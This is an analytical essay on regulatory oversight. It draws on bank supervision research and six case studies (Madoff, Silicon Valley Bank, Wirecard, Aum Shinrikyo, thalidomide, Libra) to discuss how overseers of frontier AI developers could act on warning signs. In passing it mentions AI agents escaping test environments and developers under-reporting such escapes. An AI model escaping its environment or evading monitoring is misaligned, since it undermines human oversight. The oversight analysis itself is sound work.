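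But a comparison with banks could also make AI overseers look worse than they are. A bank usually takes years to fail, so regulators can be years late in recognising its decline. A dangerous AI capability may appear with a single new model, without a five-year record that overseers could have neglected. The banks in these records are also mostly small. Frontier developers have more in common with the largest and most complex banks, which are too few for researchers to learn much from their failures.

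Rapid growth, for example, is a less useful warning sign for AI developers than for banks. It helps a bank supervisor because most banks do not grow fast. If every frontier developer is growing very fast, an overseer cannot use growth to decide which company to inspect first, though it could still be a reason to worry about all of them. Growth is known to harm banks because those in a hurry make loans that later go bad. The corresponding problem for a developer would be that its security and safety staff cannot keep up with its models. An overseer could check this directly, for instance by asking how many agents the company runs for each person who monitors them.

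The fraud estimates apply more readily, because concealment works much the same way in any industry. They suggest that overseers should expect to hear about deliberate wrongdoing from a developer's staff or from journalists before they find it themselves, and should not treat a lack of findings as proof of good conduct. The detection rate may not carry over, because listed companies must publish audited accounts, which frauds eventually contradict, while a private developer publishes much less that anyone could check.

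The most serious obstacle to testing any rating of AI developers is that there are so few of them. Suppose an institute ranks ten developers by risk and exactly one turns out to be dangerous. Even a random ranking would have a one in ten chance of putting that developer at the top, which would give it an AUC of 100%. Correia and colleagues could trust their result because they had hundreds of failures, but an overseer of AI should not wait for that many disasters.

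Overseers could instead test their ratings against more frequent and less harmful events, such as escapes from test environments, late incident reports and safeguards that fail an outside inspection. They would have to record each rating beforehand, as bank examiners do, and compare it with a forecast from a few simple figures chosen in advance. In the bank records, combining the two predicted failures two or more years ahead better than ratings alone did. A rating that predicts small incidents might still fail to predict a catastrophe with a different cause, just as ratings that tracked bad loans well gave little warning of the losses of 2022.

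## Natural experiments: what earlier and stricter intervention changes

Supervisors act against banks that are already in trouble, so although banks that had faced an enforcement action were much more likely to fail than other banks, this doesn't show that enforcement causes failure. Federal examiners are also more likely to examine troubled banks. Correia and colleagues report that they led about 60% of all examinations but 87% of those in a bank's last year, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that federal examiners make banks fail. Researchers can adjust for profits and other things they can measure, but not for reasons missing from the data, such as an examiner stepping in after a worrying conversation with a bank's treasurer.

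The way round this is to find cases where something unrelated to a bank's health decided how much supervision it got.

### Two examiners for the same bank

The Riegle Act of 1994 created a natural experiment by accident. To spare state-chartered banks two examinations in the same year, it let federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot choose which examines it next. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. Ideally, both would examine the bank at the same time, and the fixed rotation comes close to that.

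Federal examiners lowered a bank's CAMELS rating about twice as often as state examiners did, and were harsher on all six components of the rating. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were tidying up their accounts for a tougher inspection. State regulators objected that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve, but their employment could not have affected whether it was the federal or state examiners' turn to inspect a bank.

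Both kinds of examiner apply the same rules, so the gap must come from the officials or their agencies. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues suspected capture, because banks pay fees to state regulators and the gap was wider for larger banks, which pay more. In a 2013 version, they instead attributed the gap to how much regulators cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. This is some of the best evidence that an overseer becomes more lenient when it depends on the firms it oversees, although the rotation establishes only the gap, not its cause. State examiners were no slower than federal ones in 2022, so the gap may not extend to every kind of danger.

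Harsher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. The 2013 version reports that banks that state regulators had treated relatively leniently were more likely to get into severe distress later. Either the state examiners had missed weaknesses, or their leniency let the banks get worse.

### Strict examiners in the crisis of 2008

Correia and colleagues used the same rotation to study how a strict examiner affects a bank. They started from the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Banks with alternating examinations whose last one before the collapse was by a state examiner were due for a federal examiner within about 18 months. At the end of 2007, banks due for a federal examiner and banks due for a state one had similar average ratings, both about 1.58, and did not differ significantly in size, capital, profits or bad loans.

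Examiners did not follow the schedule perfectly, since federal agencies could also step in at troubled banks. Correia and colleagues therefore compared banks according to who was due, and then corrected for how often the schedule decided who came. Economists call this an instrumental variable. In its simplest form,

effect of a strict examiner = (difference in failure rates between the two groups) ÷ (difference in the share of each group that had a federal examination).

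Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the banks due for a federal examiner failed, compared with 3% of the others, and that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second had a federal examination. The estimated effect of a federal examination on the failure rate would be the 2-point difference in failures divided by the 0.5 difference in examination rates, or 4 percentage points. This works only if the schedule affected banks solely through the strictness of their examiners.

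As failures mounted, overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled, so a bank that had a strict examiner at the early visit faced closer attention for years. The estimates below cover the period to the end of 2013 and include all the effects of that visit.

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of a strict examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
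| Failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
| Days from Lehman's collapse to failure, among failed banks | 962 | −432 |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, as a share of a failed bank's assets | 22% | −9.2 points |
| Growth in lending | 14% | −5.8 points |

These figures come from the October 2025 version. In the abstract of the July 2026 revision, Correia and colleagues still report more and faster closures, lower costs per failure and a possible contraction in credit.

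The estimates of time and cost rest on only 116 failures. The 95% confidence interval for time runs from about two months to more than two years, and the cost saving is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Faster closure probably explains no more than a third of that saving. Banks with strict examiners also paid smaller dividends, which left more money in the bank, and strict examiners probably closed some banks that were in better condition to begin with.

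Strict examiners lowered the cost per failure but may have raised the total cost, because they also closed more banks. If half of the banks had strict examiners and all were the same size, the estimates imply about 50 failures per 1,000 strictly examined banks, each costing the fund about 20% of the bank's assets, and 18 failures per 1,000 other banks, each costing about 29%. The fund would then pay nearly twice as much for the strictly examined banks. Strictness might still save money later, since most of the extra banks closed would otherwise have stayed open until at least the end of 2013. Some of those would have recovered, and others might have kept losing money. The experiment cannot separate the two groups, so we don't know how many of the extra closures were false alarms.

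The harm from reduced lending is also hard to measure. Some of the lost loans were probably renewals for borrowers who could never repay. But business lending fell too, even though businesses defaulted less often than property borrowers. Strictly examined banks also had 3% fewer branches. By 2018 the gap in lending was no longer statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of about 6%.

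Tomy points out that the experiment compares strict supervision with lenient supervision, not with no supervision, and that it cannot show how strict examiners should be. It also covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, most of which got into trouble through bad loans. A large bank with political allies and a team of lawyers might respond differently to a bad rating.

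### Supervision before the damage is done

By September 2008, many banks had already made the loans that would ruin them. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2020) studied what happens when supervision weakens before firms take risks. In 1983, the federal agency that supervised savings institutions moved a regional office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move, so institutions in the region had fewer examinations until the office rebuilt its staff. These institutions grew faster and bought riskier assets than comparable institutions elsewhere, and more of them failed.

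The 1986 collapse in oil prices would have caused failures in Texas and Louisiana however good the examiners were. The collapse less convincingly explains the extra risks that institutions took while examiners were scarce, so the evidence that the shortage increased risk-taking is stronger than the evidence that it caused failures.

Lax supervision led to more failures in this case, while strict supervision led to more in 2008. The two results are compatible because an examiner who arrives before a bank makes bad loans can discourage them, but one who arrives afterwards can only make the bank admit its losses.

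Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) studied extra supervisory attention in more ordinary conditions. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts, and its staff spend more time on the largest banks in their own district, so a bank can get more attention than one of the same size elsewhere. Hirtle and colleagues compared matched banks and found that those with more attention held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, yet grew as fast and were as profitable as the others. However, the banks were not randomly assigned to districts, and matching can remove only the differences that researchers measure.

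João Granja and Christian Leuz (2024) studied the replacement of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a supervisor with a reputation for leniency. The office had overseen Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation largely blamed that failure on late corrective action, caused by inconsistent oversight by the office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Congress abolished the office, and stricter agencies took over its institutions in 2011. Granja and Leuz found that these institutions went on to lend more to small businesses than comparable banks did, by roughly 10% in an early version of the study, with the increase concentrated among institutions with plenty of capital. They attribute the increase to the new supervisors making managers correct poor lending practices.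 The institutions did not individually choose when to change supervisor, but they all changed at once, just after a crisis, so some of the increase could reflect a recovery particular to that kind of lender.

### Triggers fixed in advance

Both the strict examiner and the lenient one who takes the next turn have discretion. With prompt corrective action, Congress tried to reduce that discretion by tying supervisory measures to a bank's capital, which is roughly what would remain for its owners if it sold everything and paid its debts. The rule uses several ratios, the simplest of which compares capital with total assets.

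| Category | Capital as a share of assets | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for instance by making it sell shares, merge or replace managers |
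| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | Regulators normally have 90 days to close the bank or justify another course |

Only about 25% of the banks that failed had first received an order under this rule, mainly because their reported capital fell so late. Even in the last quarter before failure, only 58% were critically undercapitalised, the lowest level. This left regulators little time to prepare a formal order, and a bank that fell to that level had only about a 10% chance of receiving one in the next quarter.

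But the 25% probably understates the rule's reach, because it includes only published orders and some restrictions apply automatically. By their last quarter, 90% of failing banks were undercapitalised to some degree. Banks may also raise capital to stay above the rule's thresholds. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques (2001) found that banks increased their capital after the rule took effect without taking on more credit risk, although the American economy was also recovering at the time.

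The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, evaluated the rule in 2011. Every bank that had come under it for lack of capital and then failed had caused the insurance fund a loss. Relative to assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never come under the rule. This could hide some benefit, because the rule applies to the banks with the least capital, which might otherwise have caused larger losses. But GAO's explanation, that capital is a lagging measure of a bank's health, agrees with the supervisory records. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on other signs of trouble.

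Silicon Valley Bank was still classed as well capitalised in its last report before it collapsed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) calls on the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to address weaknesses in how they escalate supervisory concerns. Weak escalation is a different fault from a late trigger, because a supervisor may recognise a problem but have no procedure for turning a repeated complaint into an order.

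An earlier trigger, such as fast loan growth, would produce more false alarms, so it should lead only to a mild response, such as an extra examination. Regulators should keep drastic measures for later.

### A limit on growth: Wells Fargo

From 2018 to 2025, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing. This is a single case and not an experiment, because nobody knows how the bank would have behaved without the limit. It is still useful because the bank was far larger than the companies in the rotation studies, and an overseer could use the same measure against a fast-growing developer.

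Wells Fargo's managers set sales targets that staff could not meet honestly. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank admitted that between 2002 and 2016 thousands of employees had provided customers with millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without their consent. The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, later reviewed its own conduct and found that its examiners already knew in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints linked to sales incentives. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell in 2013. Federal and local authorities did not penalise the bank until September 2016, when they fined it $185 million, about three days of that year's profits.

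In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans within that total. It had to submit plans for a more effective board and better control of risk, carry them out, and have an independent reviewer check the results. Four directors were also to leave during the year. The limit had no end date, so unlike a fine, it became more expensive the longer the bank took to comply.

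The limit restrained Wells Fargo's size. At the end of 2024, its assets were still about $1.9 trillion, while those of its rival JPMorgan Chase had grown from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve relaxed the limit so that Wells Fargo could make emergency loans to small businesses, which shows how such a measure can hurt people other than the company's owners.

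The limit's effect on conduct is less clear. Wells Fargo changed its chief executive twice, in 2016 and 2019, and rebuilt its controls under the second new chief. But the earlier scandal and several other regulatory orders were also pressing the bank to change. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered it to pay $3.7 billion over its handling of car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, problems that the bank said it had been working to correct. On 3 June 2025 the Federal Reserve removed the limit, saying that the bank had met all the conditions for removal, including the independent reviews. The rest of the order stayed in force at that point.

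The limit began eight years after those 700 complaints, so the case cannot show what early restraint achieves, but it does show that an overseer can impose a costly restriction on a very large company for years without closing it or causing a panic. A similar limit on an AI developer would have to cover something more closely related to danger than its assets, such as the computing power it uses for training or the number of agents it runs.

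### Conditions for success

Timing seems to matter a great deal. Extra supervisory attention in ordinary conditions made banks safer without visibly reducing their growth or profits, while strictness during a crisis coincided with less lending. Agarwal and colleagues also found no sign in their data that tougher regulators held back new loans. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because the studies cover different banks and supervisory measures, and none of them separated the timing of an intervention from its strictness.

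The power to check banks' figures also mattered, because strict examiners in 2008 made banks lower their reported capital more often, which gave regulators legal grounds for stronger action. Even with a clear legal trigger, an AI overseer that relies on a developer's own count of escaped agents might never learn that the trigger had been met.

Bank supervisors could also close banks with relatively little disruption. Of the 557 banks that failed after 2000, other banks bought more than 500, usually taking over all of their deposits. Depositors with balances above the insurance limit have lost an average of only about three cents per dollar since 2008. This limits the harm from a false alarm and probably makes officials more willing to act. Nobody could sell a frontier developer over a weekend, so the banking results support inspections and limits on growth more than they support closure.

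Comparisons between banks can also mislead about the whole industry. When a strict examiner makes one bank lend less, some of its borrowers go to a competitor, so the difference in lending between the two banks overstates the loss to the public. Similarly, a restricted AI developer's customers might move to a less careful rival, which would make the restriction look better for safety than it was. A study comparing the two developers could not detect this, because the harm would occur at the rival.

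An overseer could draw lots to decide which AI developers to inspect first, then compare the number of late incident reports or failed safeguards in the two groups. With ten developers, there are 252 ways to choose five for early inspection, so if early inspection made no difference, the probability that those five would all do better than the other five would be 1 in 252. A smaller benefit would be much harder to detect, and an experiment of this size could not show whether inspections prevent a catastrophe.

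## Post-mortems: six cases from outside AI

The bank studies measure what stricter supervision changes on average, but they cannot show why a particular warning had no effect. Official investigators can sometimes find out, because they read an overseer's emails and question its staff. They can often tell which of four steps failed: recording the sign, getting it to someone with authority, believing it, or acting on it. Four of the six cases here are misses, and two are early interventions.

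### Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a well-known New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid clients with other clients' money and told them it was profit. Clients lost close to $20 billion of the money they had put in. The SEC's chairman asked its inspector general, H. David Kotz, to find out why the agency had missed the fraud, and Kotz's staff searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) lists six substantive complaints that reached the SEC between June 1992 and December 2008. SEC staff also knew of two 2001 articles that questioned how Madoff's returns could be so steady.

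Some of the complaints were specific. Harry Markopolos, a Boston investment analyst, sent versions of his complaint in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 red flags and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". In 2004, SEC examiners found emails in which employees of another firm had worked out, step by step, that Madoff could not be making the options trades he claimed.

The SEC opened two investigations and three examinations in response, but its staff never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who owns shares, but accepted copies from Madoff himself. A later team drafted a letter asking the brokers' own regulator for trading data, but did not send it because the data would take too long to review. Another official wrote to a firm that Madoff said he used to settle trades, learned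 that his account had shown no activity, and did not follow up.

Any of these checks could have exposed him. Most of the complaints rested on the same implausible returns, so together they were weaker evidence than six independent signs would have been. The depository's records were much better evidence. An honest manager with billions of dollars in shares would almost certainly have appeared in them, so finding nothing would have been nearly conclusive, even to an official who had thought fraud very unlikely.

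The warning therefore failed mainly at the third step. Kotz told senators that "a lot of people just didn't believe Madoff could be running a Ponzi scheme" (The Washington Times, 2009). Examiners looked instead for front-running, or trading ahead of customers' orders. Senator Richard Shelby said the staff had deferred more to Madoff than to the people who warned about him (Senate Banking Committee, *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure*, 2010). Information was also split between two SEC offices, which ran nearly identical examinations at the same time until Madoff told one about the other. Capture does not explain the failure, since the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that financial or personal connections had influenced the examiners.

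These incomplete examinations made matters worse, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Several private firms, which had no power to demand documents, had looked at the same red flags and decided not to invest. Their decision was easier than the SEC's, since an investor can decline on suspicion alone. Madoff confessed in December 2008, during the financial crisis, when clients asked to withdraw more money than he had.

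### Silicon Valley Bank

The most visible warning sign at Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, was its growth. Its assets rose from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to *Key Takeaways*, part of the review the Federal Reserve published in April 2023. Supervisors also knew that the bank had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and examiners noted weaknesses in how it managed that risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that examiners raised these weaknesses only as advice and made no formal finding until November 2022. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings of all kinds, about three times as many as similar banks had.

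Supervision did not keep pace with the bank's growth. Federal Reserve records show that the hours examiners spent on the bank fell between 2017 and 2019, even as it grew. The team then expanded from about eight people to 15 by December 2022, but the bank grew faster, and assets per team member rose from about $9 billion in 2019 to about $14 billion in 2022. In 2018 the Federal Reserve had also raised the asset threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer supervision of this bank by at least three years.

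Supervisors had their clearest chance to act in late 2021. A new team had taken over, and its first examination of the bank's liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who want their money back) led to six findings on a single day in November. The team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but it and its senior colleagues decided they could not yet support this because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. New reviewers should continue an existing file because they need its evidence, but this case shows that they can also feel obliged to disprove the old rating.

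Supervisors eventually downgraded Silicon Valley Bank's overall rating from 2 to 3 in August 2022. (Some accounts say the rating was still 2 when the bank collapsed, but the Federal Reserve's table shows the change.) They then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. Several agencies had to comment on it, and some wanted to see whether later examinations would add anything. After more than seven months it was still a draft. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew over $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

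This warning failed at the last step, and the reason is politically disputed. The 2023 review attributes the failure partly to a change of policy after 2018. In interviews, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting, although no formal rule required it. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, presented preliminary findings from a second review, by the consultancy Starling. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022. It blamed unclear authority and a long-standing culture in which some staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain. It concluded that the delay was not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive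 from Randal Quarles, who then held Bowman's post.

Senator Elizabeth Warren said that the new review appeared to "rewrite history". Senators had already alleged, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that Starling had deep connections to Quarles. Starling's founder promised to be apolitical, but several former Federal Reserve employees refused to take part, according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. The Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the findings.

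Both reviews describe supervisors who knew about serious weaknesses and waited for more proof, but they give different explanations for that habit. The FDIC, which Quarles did not run, also concluded in 2023 that it could have acted sooner against Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. This suggests that the habit was not limited to the Federal Reserve, but the FDIC had adopted some of the same policy changes, so the Signature case does not settle which explanation is right.

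Bowman has since said that none of supervisors' 54 findings about the bank from 2019 onwards dealt with its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed's Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. But the 2023 review lists six findings on liquidity and one on interest-rate modelling. She may mean that supervisors criticised the bank's plans and models in these findings but did not require it to change its deposits or bonds. If so, they recorded faults in the bank's procedures while its largest risks remained.

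### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments, announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then examined how the German authorities had checked the company's accounts. Under Germany's two-tier system, a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined accounts first, and BaFin, the state's financial regulator, could take over in certain circumstances.

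ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) criticises FREP for not thoroughly following up allegations by whistleblowers and journalists while examining Wirecard's 2014 accounts. FREP then missed further allegations in the international press and did not select the company for examination from 2016 to 2018, and BaFin did not ask it to. The BaFin team responsible for company accounts did not know about relevant articles, including some followed by a sharp fall in Wirecard's share price. In early 2019, journalists questioned whether a large part of Wirecard's business existed, but FREP and BaFin did not extend their examination to it until October.

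The rules also made each body wait for the other. BaFin could take over an examination from FREP only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it neither requested nor received enough detail to form any. Both had a duty to notify prosecutors of suspected crimes, but ESMA judged that they might lack the power to demand the information needed to turn an allegation into a suspicion strong enough to report. Confidentiality rules also limited what the two bodies could tell each other.

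BaFin did act quickly against Wirecard's critics. Some of them were short sellers, who sell borrowed shares and profit if the price falls, so they have as much reason to spread false rumours as to look for fraud. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against several short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists after the company collapsed. ESMA excluded short selling from its review, although it had issued an opinion supporting the ban.

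BaFin had recorded the allegations and responded to them, but it believed the company. ESMA considered both bodies' resources adequate, so it ruled out a shortage of staff as an explanation. ESMA was less satisfied with BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted, and members of a team that supplied market information had traded in Wirecard securities. ESMA found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions.

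Private auditors eventually took the decisive steps. Wirecard's supervisory board had hired KPMG to answer the allegations, and in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the disputed revenue. In June the company's regular auditor, EY, refused to approve its accounts. Germany has since abolished the two-tier system and given BaFin sole responsibility.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people, including one who died in 2020, and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned former senior members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a Center for a New American Security report on how the group developed.

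The group had been killing people for years. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the families of recruits, along with his wife and baby son. Police treated the case as a disappearance, although there was an Aum badge in the family's flat. A few months later they received an anonymous map showing where the baby's body was, but they searched the area and did not find the body. In 1993 residents of Tokyo complained about foul smells from an Aum building, and the group refused to let officials inspect it. In June 1994 members released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute against the group, and killed eight people. The police wrongly suspected a resident who had called for help and whose own wife was gravely injured.

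Most of these signs were split among separate police forces. Kanagawa's police handled Sakamoto's disappearance, Nagano's handled the Matsumoto attack, and the group's main compound was in a third prefecture, Yamanashi. Parliament amended the police law in 1996 to make it easier for forces to pursue such crimes across their boundaries. Officials also hesitated because Aum had registered as a religious corporation in August 1989, three months before the Sakamoto murders, and the police were wary of seeming to persecute a religion. They had good reason for caution, since Japan's pre-war governments had suppressed religious groups. But the police needed no special law or theory about terrorism to investigate a murder, and solving the Sakamoto case in 1990 might have stopped the group while it was much weaker.

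By the end of 1994 police had found chemical traces linking Aum's compound to nerve gas, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995. Aum then got rid of most of its stock. In February members kidnapped a man in Tokyo. This brought in the capital's much larger police force, which planned a raid for 22 March. Aum's leaders expected a raid and attacked the subway on 20 March to disrupt it. An overseer that has waited until an actor is powerful must therefore also consider what the actor will do when it expects intervention soon. Acting in 1990 would have carried less of this risk, because Aum had much less to strike back with then.

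Danzig and colleagues also describe several earlier attempts at mass killing that failed, most of them unnoticed by anyone outside the group. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. Each attempt gave the group another chance to succeed, even though a record of failures can look like incompetence.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The agency gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there a month earlier. Under a 1938 law, the company could begin selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

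Kelsey and her colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, thought the evidence of safety was poor. The company had submitted many testimonials from doctors but little about how the body absorbed the drug or the effects of long-term use. She repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She suspected the company already knew about this. She also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Company representatives contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

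In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its German maker withdrew it. The drug harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey had not predicted this, and the only harm she had evidence of was nerve damage. But even a modest suspicion was enough to justify waiting, because other sedatives were available and delaying a safe drug would have done patients little harm. Thalidomide's makers could point out, though, that barbiturate overdoses killed people and an overdose of their drug seemed not to.

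The law that made the company supply the evidence does not by itself explain why the FDA withheld approval. Canada had a similar law, but its officials approved the same company's drug in November 1960. It stayed on sale there until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal, and more than 100 Canadian children were born with injuries. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that Kelsey's scepticism reflected standards that FDA scientists had developed before she arrived. If he is right, the law gave officials the power to block the drug, but their use of that power depended on the agency's existing standards.

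The veto also had a large gap, because a company could hand out an unapproved drug for research. Richardson-Merrell had distributed about 2.5 million tablets this way to more than 1,000 American doctors. The FDA counted 17 affected babies in the United States. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on testing, ended automatic approval, and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The EU AI Act's exemption for research and testing leaves a comparable gap.

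### Libra

On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency that it planned to launch with 27 partners, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. A reserve of ordinary currencies would back Libra, and Facebook's more than two billion users would be able to send it to one another across borders. Libra had not yet caused any harm, so the warning signs were how fast it might grow and Facebook's record on privacy. That July the company agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its privacy violations.

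France's finance minister objected on the day of the announcement, and the chair of the relevant US House committee asked Facebook to stop work on the project. In July, Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell told Congress that Libra could not go ahead until Facebook had dealt with serious concerns about money laundering, privacy and financial stability. A G7 working group led by Benoît Cœuré of the European Central Bank reported in October that no such global currency should begin operating until its backers had adequately addressed the risks.

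None of these bodies had a law written for a private world currency. Their power came from their influence over companies that Facebook needed. That October, two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe that joining Libra would bring closer scrutiny of their other business. All three left within days, and PayPal had already gone. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then promised not to launch Libra anywhere without the approval of American regulators. The project, renamed Diem, was reduced to coins each backed by a single currency, but it still did not get permission. In January 2022 it sold its assets to Silvergate, a Californian bank.

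The response succeeded by the G7 working group's standard, since the currency never began operating with the risks unresolved. But David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that officials had killed it for political reasons after it had dealt with their concerns. Central banks also had an interest in stopping Libra, which might have competed with the money they issue.

Neither view can be tested, because Libra never launched. The loss from a false alarm could be large. Migrants sent about $550 billion to poorer countries in 2019 and paid fees of around 7%, so a currency that cut those fees by one percentage point would have saved them $5.5 billion a year. In 2025 Congress passed a law allowing companies to issue similar coins, which suggests that legislators considered the technology acceptable. But the same law bars large non-financial companies from issuing them without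 the unanimous approval of a committee of officials, so Congress still seems to have been worried about a company like Facebook issuing a currency.

### What the interventions had in common

| Case | First clear sign | Decisive action | Where the warning failed | Who had to prove the case | Did one official see the whole record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madoff | 1992 | None before he confessed in 2008 | Belief | The SEC | No |
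| Silicon Valley Bank | 2017 | Closure in 2023, during a run | Action | The supervisors | Mostly, from 2021 |
| Wirecard | 2015–16 | None before its collapse in 2020 | Reaching the right staff; belief | FREP and BaFin | No |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1989 | Raid in 1995, after the attack | Reaching one police force; action | The police | No |
| Thalidomide | 1960 | Refusal in 1960 | It did not fail | The company | Yes |
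| Libra | 2019 | Joint opposition in 2019 | It did not fail | In practice, Facebook | No, but the plan was public |

Legal authority does not distinguish the two groups. The SEC could demand Madoff's records and the Japanese police could investigate a murder, yet neither stopped the harm. The governments that opposed Libra had no clear power over it at first, but they could put pressure on the project before it started, through licences and regulated partners. Frontier developers also depend on other companies, such as suppliers of chips and computing power, so an overseer without an AI law might still have some influence.

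The burden of proof fits the six cases better. In both interventions, the company had to satisfy officials before it could begin, and in all four misses, officials thought they needed a strong case before they could act. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors said so in interviews. Canada's approval of thalidomide shows that putting the burden on the company is not enough. The burden of proof is also hard to separate from timing. Thalidomide and Libra were new products that no American customer yet relied on, so officials could refuse permission without taking anything away from anyone, whereas the other four cases concerned organisations that were already operating.

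Independence is less consistently related to the results. Kelsey had no ties to the company, and her superiors did not give way to its complaints. But the officials who opposed Libra had an interest of their own, which pushed them towards acting. The SEC's examiners had no improper connection with Madoff but still deferred to him because of his reputation. BaFin's closeness to the finance ministry was a weakness, although nobody has shown that it changed a decision.

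Seeing the whole record probably helps, but it is not always enough. If one official had read all the complaints about Madoff, or one police force had handled all of Aum's crimes, each sign would have made the others more convincing. At Silicon Valley Bank, a single team had most of the evidence from 2021 on and still waited. Kelsey's file was small enough for one person to master in weeks, an advantage no overseer of a frontier developer will have.

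In two of the misses, the authorities were quick to suspect someone else. BaFin pursued journalists and short sellers, and the police in Matsumoto pursued a victim's husband. These overseers applied a lower threshold for acting against people with little power than against an established company or a registered religion. Merely encouraging officials to be bolder could therefore produce more errors of this kind, unless they also have to test the accusation with the person who made it.

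### Selection, hindsight and a false alarm

Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often overseers give warning signs too little weight. Even Kelsey became famous only because thalidomide did so much harm elsewhere. The SEC received hundreds of thousands of tips a year, and no inquiry has counted how many detailed accusations of fraud turned out to be wrong. The cases also cannot establish that the burden of proof determined whether overseers intervened. If an irrelevant feature occurred in two of the six cases, the chance that those would be the two where overseers intervened is 1 in 15. With four such features to try, the chance that at least one would match the interventions is about 1 in 4, and that figure does not account for the non-random selection of cases.

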